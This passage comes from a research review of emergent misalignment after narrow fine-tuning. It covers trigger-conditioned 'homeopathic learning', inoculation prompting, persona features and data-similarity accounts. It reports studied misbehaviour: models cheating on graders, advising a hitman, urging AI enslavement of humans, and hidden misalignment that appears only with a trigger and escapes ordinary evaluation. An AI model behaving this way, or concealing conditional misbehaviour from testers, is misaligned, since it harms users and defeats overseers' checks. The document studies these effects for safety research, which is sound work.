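Removing or adding one group of examples can be misleading if that group's effect depends on another group. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found flawed examples that had almost no effect alone but a large effect once the researchers added clean ones. The title refers to homeopathy's false claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

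Their main safety experiment used an inoculation prompt, a technique introduced by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). The training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. In the flawed examples, an assistant cheated on harmless tasks to satisfy the grading criterion, under a prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were a small Qwen model's own answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." After fine-tuning, the researchers asked unrelated questions and had an LLM judge look for misaligned answers, such as encouraging a user to carry someone else's locked suitcase to Canada for $3,000.

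After fine-tuning on 970 flawed examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before fine-tuning. When clean examples replaced 80 per cent of the flawed ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent, though it was only 4.5 per cent under the ordinary assistant prompt. The total number of examples stayed at 970, so extra training can't explain the rise. These figures are averages over three runs, each measured at the point in training where its rate was highest. That choice inflates the figures somewhat, but it applies to both datasets.

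Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three other experiments:

- A model with instructions to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and a second model learned from the lists, which contained no German. The clean lists came from the original model and were for other users.
- Requests from Michael got bird names that are no longer in use, while requests from other users got names that still are. The researchers looked for a 19th-century persona in answers to general questions.
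- An image classifier learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they had a white patch in one corner. The clean images were the same digits without that patch, correctly labelled. The test used patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never had the patch in training.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Flawed examples only | With matching clean data | With other clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
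| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0–9.7% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | Almost none |
| Digit misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

The trigger is whatever marks the flawed examples: the inoculation prompt, the name Michael or the patch. The digit experiment is especially well controlled. Its results are averaged over 20 runs, and every run had the same number of training steps, so adding 9,000 clean images reduced the number of times the network was trained on each flawed image from about 38 to 8. The misreadings still became about six times as common. Adding correctly labelled images of the other digits instead made the misreadings slightly rarer.

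### Working the regression with small numbers

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two features, the task and the trigger. Each flawed example contains both, so it is impossible to tell from these examples alone which feature predicts the unwanted trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

Let *t* be how much of the trait the model attributes to the task and *g* how much it attributes to the trigger, where 1 is the full trait. With *p* flawed and *k* clean examples, the regression minimises

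*p*(1 − *t* − *g*)² + *kt*² + *at*² + *cg*².

The first term is the error on the flawed examples and the second the error on the clean ones. The last two are penalties that keep the model close to its starting point. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the network represents the kind of task much more strongly than a mere name, so a smaller adjustment is enough to link the trait to the task. Setting the slopes to zero gives

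(*a* + *k*)*t* = *cg* = *p*(1 − *t* − *g*),

and therefore

*g* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *k*)).

If there are 20 flawed examples and no clean ones, with *a* = 1 and *c* = 20, training ties 20 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (*t*) | Attributed to the trigger (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 199 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

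An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so only *g* affects the answer. *g* grows about tenfold even though the flawed examples are the same. If the total is fixed at 200 examples, *g* is 0.05 when all are flawed, 0.72 when half are, and zero when none are. Clarke and colleagues multiply *k* by a similarity *q* between 0 and 1 to allow for clean data that only partly resembles the flawed data, so clean data makes no difference when *q* = 0.

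The formula captures the general pattern and plausibly explains why contrast matters, but it is only a rough model of how a network learns. It predicts a peak at an equal mixture for perfectly matched data, but German answers peaked at 30 per cent flawed examples in sets of 30,000. The formula would put the peak there only if the similarity were about 0.18, which seems low for nearly identical requests, although the peak did move between repeats. The formula also can't explain why 50,000 flawed lists taught a small Gemma model to answer in German with no clean ones in the training data, or why the effect vanished when the researchers used a simpler training algorithm.

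### Why examples can't always be judged separately

In the worked example, adding the first clean example raises *g* from 0.045 to 0.083, while adding the 200th raises it by about 0.0001. The clean example is the same in both cases, so its effect depends partly on the other training data. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the clean example, yet it helps cause the misbehaviour. Likewise, a developer who tested only the flawed examples could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

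When two groups of data may interact, a researcher should train on neither, on each alone and on both. With the German lists in sets of 30,000, the rate of the behaviour was 0 per cent when the lists were all clean or all flawed, but reached 58.7 per cent with one mixture of the two. Both groups are causes by the interventionist standard, since changing either would change the outcome, but there is no good way to say what percentage of the behaviour each group caused.

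Groups of examples can also substitute for each other. If either of two groups is enough to teach a model a habit, the model will still learn it when only one is removed, and a researcher who tests them separately may wrongly conclude that neither group contributes. Similarly, induction heads still formed after researchers removed the most influential text.

Data from an earlier stage of training can matter as much as data in the same set. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which learning to cheat for rewards led to broader misalignment. Adding documents that broke the association between cheating for rewards and bad behaviour eliminated this broader misalignment.

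Adding clean data probably does not usually produce homeopathic learning. Goodfire's medical advice did much less harm when it made up a small proportion of the training data. When Clarke and colleagues used risky financial advice, the flawed examples were enough to make the model misaligned. Clean data removed the misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts with the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of hidden failure after several common fixes. A firm that added clean conversations and tested only ordinary messages could therefore conclude that it had removed the misalignment when the model was still misaligned on certain prompts.

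### Internal routes and the cost of another run

Even a perfect retraining experiment does not show how the data changed the network. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about good AIs may have learned a generally better character, or something narrower about what an AI does in high-stakes situations. Personality tests favour the narrower explanation, because the pretrained models differed little on broad traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism. The models might also have learned to recognise which option sounds more responsible. Comparing the models' activations, and steering them with any difference found, could help to distinguish these possibilities.

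Clarke and colleagues took a first step of this kind with the German lists by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along a direction for answering in German. In a model that had learned only from flawed lists, the activations moved slightly, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, but the model never answered in German. In a model that had also learned from clean lists, they moved by 600 for Michael and hardly at all for other names. The shift for Michael was close to the total shift of 736 produced by an explicit instruction to use German. These measurements involved no intervention, so the next test would be to subtract the German direction and see whether Michael gets answers in English.

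Cost rules out most such experiments on the largest models. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. Three runs for each of the four datasets would have cost about $420,000. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the same 12 runs with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens would cost about $42 million.

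Altering only the end of pretraining takes far less compute, because researchers can reuse one model and train it on another billion tokens instead of 550 billion. This is the right experiment for a developer deciding what to add to an existing model. It is a poor substitute for removing text from the whole of pretraining, because bad examples made the post-trained model worse when they were added at the end but better when they were present throughout.

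## Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning: the evidence for persona features

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it with many different datasets and examine the internal representations of each resulting model. They have done this most thoroughly for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. A leading explanation is that this fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona, a character the model learned to simulate during pretraining.

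### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the original experiment, first reported in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaw.

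The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about their husband, and said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

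Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused such requests. A general loss of safety training is therefore a poor explanation.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions if the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching.

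The last comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

### The persona account, premise by premise

The persona account explains this in four steps.

1. To predict text by and about many kinds of people, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including bad ones.
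2. An assistant that inserts a security flaw without being asked is behaving more like a malicious character than like a competent, honest one. The flawed examples are therefore evidence about which character is answering.
3. Fine-tuning makes the flawed answers more likely, and one easy way to do this is to make the assistant more like the malicious character.
4. That character also lies and gives dangerous advice, so the model starts doing these things too.

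The second step follows Bayes' rule. For each example,

new odds of a bad character = old odds × P(answer | bad character) / P(answer | good character).

Suppose the odds of a bad character rather than a good one start at 1 to 999, and a bad character is ten times as likely to write insecure code that the user didn't request. After three examples of such code, the odds are 1,000 to 999, or about even. If the user did request insecure code, both characters might write it equally often, and the odds would then stay at 1 to 999 however many examples there were.

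Real fine-tuning can't work exactly this way. By this calculation, the bad character would be almost certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers.

The first step is consistent with an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. This model also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't require the training that turns a model into an assistant. The rate of misalignment is hard to measure because the model answered every question with code, and malicious code could reflect either the habit it learned in fine-tuning or broader misalignment.

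### Anthropic's general version and its limits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account from emergent misalignment to AI assistants in general. The three Anthropic researchers propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. On this view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. The researchers credit the general idea to earlier writers.

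Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona model is. On one view they discuss, the network is only a simulator, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. They also consider simple mechanisms for switching between characters. Suppose a developer trains a network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the network misleads users although no character is lying, so a search for a dishonest persona might find nothing.

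Post-training can change how a model predicts a user's text, as well as how the Assistant speaks. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. It continued with the result that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the purely pretrained model behind it usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but the result also fits the view that the network has acquired preferences.

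Some mistakes, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that a simple sum is correct and then affirming it, don't resemble the behaviour of any plausible person. Marks and colleagues attribute them to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers specify in advance which mistakes would count against it. Emergent misalignment is a better test, because researchers can look inside the network for a representation of the bad character.

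### The toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made it broadly misaligned. They then searched for the cause.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the purely pretrained GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text.
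2. They measured how much the average strength of each feature rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 test prompts, and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases.
3. They added each candidate's direction to the original assistant's activations, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment.
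4. They subtracted these directions in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour stopped.

The strongest feature was feature 10, which the researchers call the toxic persona. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on prompts that tell the assistant to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets.

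The autoencoder learned its features from the pretrained model, so fine-tuning can't have created them. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something already there. But the method could not easily have found a feature that fine-tuning did create, so it doesn't establish that existing features explain all of the misbehaviour. The researchers also chose the ten features by their effects on the 44 test prompts, which probably makes those effects somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts.

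OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong advice, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a single number, whereas each bad answer written by another model might carry a lot of information about how a misaligned model writes. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

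However, the evidence points to several features rather than a single evil character. Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Different training datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any one feature.

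The feature can also become more active without broad misbehaviour. It was clearly stronger when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, but misalignment appeared only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. In a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tasks, the feature became more active while the misalignment score stayed at zero. That model was more deceptive in other tests, so the feature may be a useful early warning. It may also need to reach some threshold, or combine with other features, before it changes the model's answers.

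Some models fine-tuned on flawed human-written text showed the reverse pattern: they got high misalignment scores, but the toxic persona was hardly active. They also gave incoherent answers, and fine-tuning on harmless human-written text had nearly the same effect. The low persona activity suggests that these models had a different problem, which could be mistaken for emergent misalignment from the scores alone.

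### Persona vectors and a shared direction

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation, but researchers can find a direction for a trait with a simpler method. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait and takes the average difference between the model's activations with and without that trait. Researchers can use the resulting vector to steer the model or to monitor the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts and fine-tuning both act through these vectors, as one would expect if fine-tuning makes permanent the kind of change in character that a prompt can make temporarily. The vector for evil also breaks down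 into autoencoder features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so it probably combines several related concepts.

In the same year, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction for emergent misalignment, and that ablating it reduces the misbehaviour. This would mean that different flawed datasets lead to broad misalignment through much the same internal change. Later work disputes this, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

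*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a misalignment direction in the same way, from 50 prompts that each have one aligned and one misaligned answer. It notes that the direction may also capture differences in content or style. For example, if the misaligned answers often mention crime, the direction will partly encode the topic of crime, and two models could share it because their answers cover the same topics.

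Another problem is that a direction taken from a misaligned model may describe the change caused by fine-tuning without having existed before it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It then intervenes on these directions to test whether they are necessary and sufficient for the misbehaviour, using interventions on an equal number of random directions as a control.

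### Persona features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) repeated OpenAI's kind of analysis on four open assistants, then looked for the text the features came from. They fine-tuned one copy of each assistant on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies excludes changes that come merely from training on the subject. The copies trained on harmful advice had misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent, while those trained on good advice never exceeded 0.5 per cent.

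For each model, the researchers listed the 200 features that harmful training had raised most in each subject. They used the features' labels to pick about 30 that seemed relevant, such as ones for sarcasm, manipulation or prompts that ask for an assistant without rules. They then added each feature to a model trained on good advice. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that any single feature produced while no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

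| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Label of the strongest | Rate with that feature | Rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

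As a baseline, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same top 200. The comparison is demanding because harmful fine-tuning had strengthened these features too. In the three smaller models, the best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06 to 0.20 per cent for random features and 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for selected ones. Most of the selected features therefore did little, but the labels were a useful guide to which features could cause misalignment.

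Fine-tuning may not work mainly through these features, however. Gemma 3's rate of 62 per cent is well above any rate that fine-tuning produced, so steering probably pushed the feature further than training had. The features that rose most in training also did not have the strongest steering effects. Qwen's Machiavellian feature, for instance, ranked only 1,430th among the features that rose after training on bad security advice, so it is unlikely to be the main reason that model misbehaved.

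If subtracting a feature reduces misalignment, that also doesn't establish that fine-tuning caused the problem through that feature, because many directions seem able to move a model back towards ordinary assistant behaviour. Subtracting the Machiavellian feature reduced misalignment to 4.2 per cent in the medical Qwen model, where the feature had ranked 645th, but only to 17.9 per cent in the legal one, where it had ranked 107th. Strengthening features that harmful training had weakened worked just as well. In the medical Gemma 2 model, adding a feature labelled "Polite uncertainty markers" cut misalignment from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent.

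### One million web documents

To find out what kind of pretraining text might have produced the persona features, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly each page activated the features that caused misalignment. The top pages included fan descriptions of villains, accounts of abuse and coercive control, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. The top pages for the sarcasm features covered many subjects and shared only a tone.

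The developers of these four models have not published their pretraining text, so the pages came from a public collection used as a proxy. Nobody knows whether a particular page was in any model's training data. The ranking is also correlational. A villain's biography written after a model finished training could rank first, although it can't have taught the model anything. Activation shows what a feature responds to now, which may differ from the text that formed it. Removing such pages before pretraining would be a direct test, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford that experiment.

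Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 pages strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. This shows that training on such text can strengthen a persona feature in a finished assistant, but it is uncertain whether similar text created the feature in the first place.

### Human-written pages and model-written answers

The next experiment tested whether the retrieved pages could make a model misbehave. The researchers filtered the pages for quality and harmful content, and for each page had a model write a question that the page could answer. GPT-4o-mini then either tidied the page into an answer, keeping its content and tone, or wrote a new question and answer inspired by the page. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate throughout.

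| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, tidied | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| New answers based on retrieved pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| New answers based on random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The few misaligned answers came from models that were often incoherent, much like OpenAI's models trained on human text. The synthetic examples caused more misalignment and left the model mostly coherent. Synthetic examples based on Gemma 3's pages made Gemma 2 misaligned too.

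The gap between 10.42 and 3.96 per cent suggests that the content of the retrieved pages mattered, but it rests on single training runs and answers to only eight questions. All four comparisons that Vetter and colleagues could make between retrieved and random pages went in the same direction, though only this one was statistically significant on its own. Selection may also explain part of the gap, because the retrieved pages had passed a filter that scored them for harmful content, while the researchers used all 1,100 random pages they sampled. A fairer control would use pages with equally high harm scores but weak activation of the persona feature. If those pages had as large an effect, the harmful content would be responsible whether or not it activated the feature.

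It is less clear why new answers worked better than tidied pages. The tidied pages came with questions too, so the question-and-answer format alone doesn't explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic examples attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. This fits the persona account, since a villainous answer from an assistant is evidence about the assistant in a way that a page about a villain is not. Their suggestion would also explain why stories about well-behaved AIs can change Claude's behaviour, because these stories describe the kind of character Claude is supposed to be.

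A simpler possibility is that models learn more smoothly from text that resembles their own. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes to human-written answers, fine-tuning on the edited answers caused less incoherence. Researchers could separate these explanations by paying people to write harmful answers in the assistant's role. If fine-tuning on those answers caused coherent misalignment, the role would matter more than the machine-written phrasing.

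### The same answers under a different instruction

Inoculation prompting applies the legitimate-reason comparison to prevention by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three datasets, although the models still showed the narrow behaviours they were trained on.

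The meaning of the prompt matters. For the insecure code, a prompt that described the assistant as writing code with subtle errors also worked. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not work, and neither did an arbitrary string of characters.

On the persona account, insecure code is not evidence of bad character when the prompt asks for it, because the assistant is only following instructions. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then close to 1. Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on surprise. With the usual loss, training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.6 under the inoculation prompt. The initial push is 0.98 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so training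 with the inoculation prompt puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. This fits the finding of Wichers and colleagues that a prompt inoculates better if it elicits the behaviour strongly before training.

The surprise explanation doesn't require a persona. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. With the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in the training data, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when tested without the prompt. Because inoculation also works on traits unrelated to good or bad character, it is weaker evidence for the persona account than it may seem.

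Earlier training also affects what a prompt can do. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as one that explicitly mentioned Spanish. The same approach worked less well for Alice, a character who wrote in capitals. The Bob result connects the two kinds of explanation, because the earlier examples created an association in the network that changed what the model learned from later examples.

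Inoculation also shows that a data explanation has to include the prompts as well as the bad answers. Models trained on the same answers generalised differently depending on whether the inoculation prompt was present. The data still caused the difference, because the prompt is part of each training example. An audit that covered only the insecure code, and not the requests around it, would miss the cause.

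Inoculated models can still misbehave in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in the original legitimate-reason comparison. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes looked aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues from those educational requests.

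Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn conditional personas, which appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. The persona account needs an addition like this because a request for secure code does not imply that the assistant is malicious. Researchers could test the idea by measuring the toxic-persona feature in an inoculated model with and without the cue. If the feature rose only with the cue, the wording learned in fine-tuning would be controlling a persona learned in pretraining. If the model misbehaved while the feature stayed low, something other than that persona would have to be the cause.

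## Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning: the evidence for generalisation from the data

If fine-tuned models misbehave most when a prompt resembles their training data, that resemblance might explain emergent misalignment without a persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that a persona feature "controls" the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the training prompts badly, and that this behaviour spreads most to prompts the network represents similarly.

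### Measuring how close a prompt is to the data

Li and colleagues measured this similarity before the harmful fine-tuning, in the assistant that served as the base model.

1. They ran the assistant on the training prompts and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one layer.
2. They averaged these activations to get a centroid, *μ*.
3. They ran the assistant on a test prompt, recorded its activations *h* at the same place, and calculated

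   distance = 1 − *h*ᵀ*μ* / (|*h*| |*μ*|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The distance is therefore 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and there are two training prompts, with activations (6, 2) and (2, 4). The centroid is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Test prompt | Activations | Cosine with centroid | Cosine distance | Straight-line distance |
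|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| B | (6, 8) | 48/50 = 0.96 | 0.04 | 5.4 |
| C | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.5 |

Cosine distance ignores length, so A and B are equally close to the data, although B is the furthest away in a straight line. The two measures gave opposite results for a Gemma assistant trained on insecure code, where evilness fell with cosine distance but rose with straight-line distance. Li and colleagues found that the activations in this model all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. They don't know why length is related to misbehaviour.

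This explanation from the data also relies on a representation, because two assistants can encode the same prompts differently and the training text alone doesn't determine the distances. The dispute with the persona account is therefore about what the network learns from the flawed examples, and both sides need to examine the network's internal representations to find out.

### What the distance predicts

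The main test used 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues chose prompts that a small assistant could answer harmfully when told to be evil. They fine-tuned six assistants on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of assistant and training data. GPT-5.4 then scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared the groups' distances with their average evilness scores.

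The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness fell at every step away from the data. Before the harmful fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already producing worse answers. The pattern also held without the filter for prompts that invite harmful answers.

Averaging over groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If the correlation for single prompts is *r*, and the remaining variation in evilness is independent, groups of *m* prompts have a correlation of

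*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*m*).

With groups of 20, a correlation of −0.22 becomes −0.71, close to the average Pearson correlation of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report. On these assumptions, distance explains only about 5 per cent of the variation between single prompts. It helps predict which kinds of prompt are risky but is little help in predicting any one answer.

Li and colleagues also report each model's result at the layer where the correlation was strongest, which inflates the figure somewhat. The pattern appeared at many layers, so this selection did not create it. The judge is another weakness, because its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers. Random scoring errors would be more likely to hide a real pattern than to produce a false one, but a judge that was harsher on some kinds of answer could produce a false pattern. All the models learned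 from example answers, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds after reinforcement learning, which can also cause emergent misalignment.

Distance may also partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to translate a sentence, and open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the three advice datasets. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer. Fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings. Open-endedness can't fully explain the distance pattern, because the pattern also appeared for the insecure code, where open-endedness was not strongly linked to distance. To separate the two effects for the advice datasets, researchers would need to compare equally open-ended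 prompts at different distances.

### The same content in a different format

If similarity to the data matters, changing the format of the training examples should change how far the misbehaviour spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly told a user that a new exercise routine disqualified them from giving blood, and the code version was a program that applied the same false rule. They also turned unpopular tastes in art and music into code, and insecure code into conversational advice about programming. In every comparison, the code version caused less misalignment on the original test questions, by an average of 52.5 per cent.

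The false claims were the same in both versions, so the content alone doesn't determine how far misbehaviour spreads. Similarity to the test questions could explain the difference, since they are conversational and advice resembles them more than code does. The persona account can also explain it, because giving a worried person false medical advice seems malicious, while a wrong rule in a program could be an honest bug. Asking the test questions in code format would help to separate these explanations. The models trained on code should then misbehave more if similarity matters most, but the models trained on advice should still misbehave more if apparent malice matters most.

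Askin and colleagues varied topic and task separately by building 12 harmful datasets from three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic, so the spread seems to depend more on what the user asks the model to do than on the subject. For example, a model that has learned to tutor badly in medicine is more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries.

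Good behaviour spread differently from bad behaviour. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned models on good examples of almost any one task, misalignment fell to nearly zero across all four. A simple similarity account does not predict this asymmetry, but it would make sense if the good examples restored an assistant character that earlier safety training had established.

How far a narrow habit spreads also depends on how thoroughly the model learns it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often models showed a trait inside and outside the training domain. It used the probit scale, on which a rate of 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. For a given pair of domains, five models with various training settings fell along roughly the same straight line. Two datasets can therefore seem to differ in how far their effects spread only because a model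 learned one of them better.

### Directions that do not transfer

The earlier claim that separately fine-tuned models converge on one misalignment direction was based mostly on advice datasets. Li and colleagues used the same method to extract directions from models trained on other formats, then compared the directions.

| Assistant | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
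| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The cosine of 0.46 for medical advice in two formats therefore means the models learned something in common. The cosines near zero are strong evidence that misaligned models do not all share one direction.

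Li and colleagues also ablated misalignment directions in the Olmo assistant trained on bad medical advice. Before ablation, it gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the comparison covered a single pair of models and did not include a random direction. Still, a direction that caused misalignment in both models should have lowered the rate.

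*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found more overlap among three copies of a small Qwen assistant, one trained on medical advice, one on financial advice and one on sports advice. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three models. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial model, and by less in the other two. The experiment included no model trained on code, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues.

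*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the best evidence for a shared structure that includes code. A Qwen assistant read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, which avoids the problem of format. The differences in activations for code, medicine, finance and sport overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared part to the original assistant caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

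A model may therefore have a general representation of reckless speakers even if fine-tuning on code and on advice moves it in different directions. However, removing the part that the two changes share during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have learned too little to misbehave elsewhere. Removing the shared part only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about a third. These results all come from experiments on one assistant.

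### Personas that depend on the context

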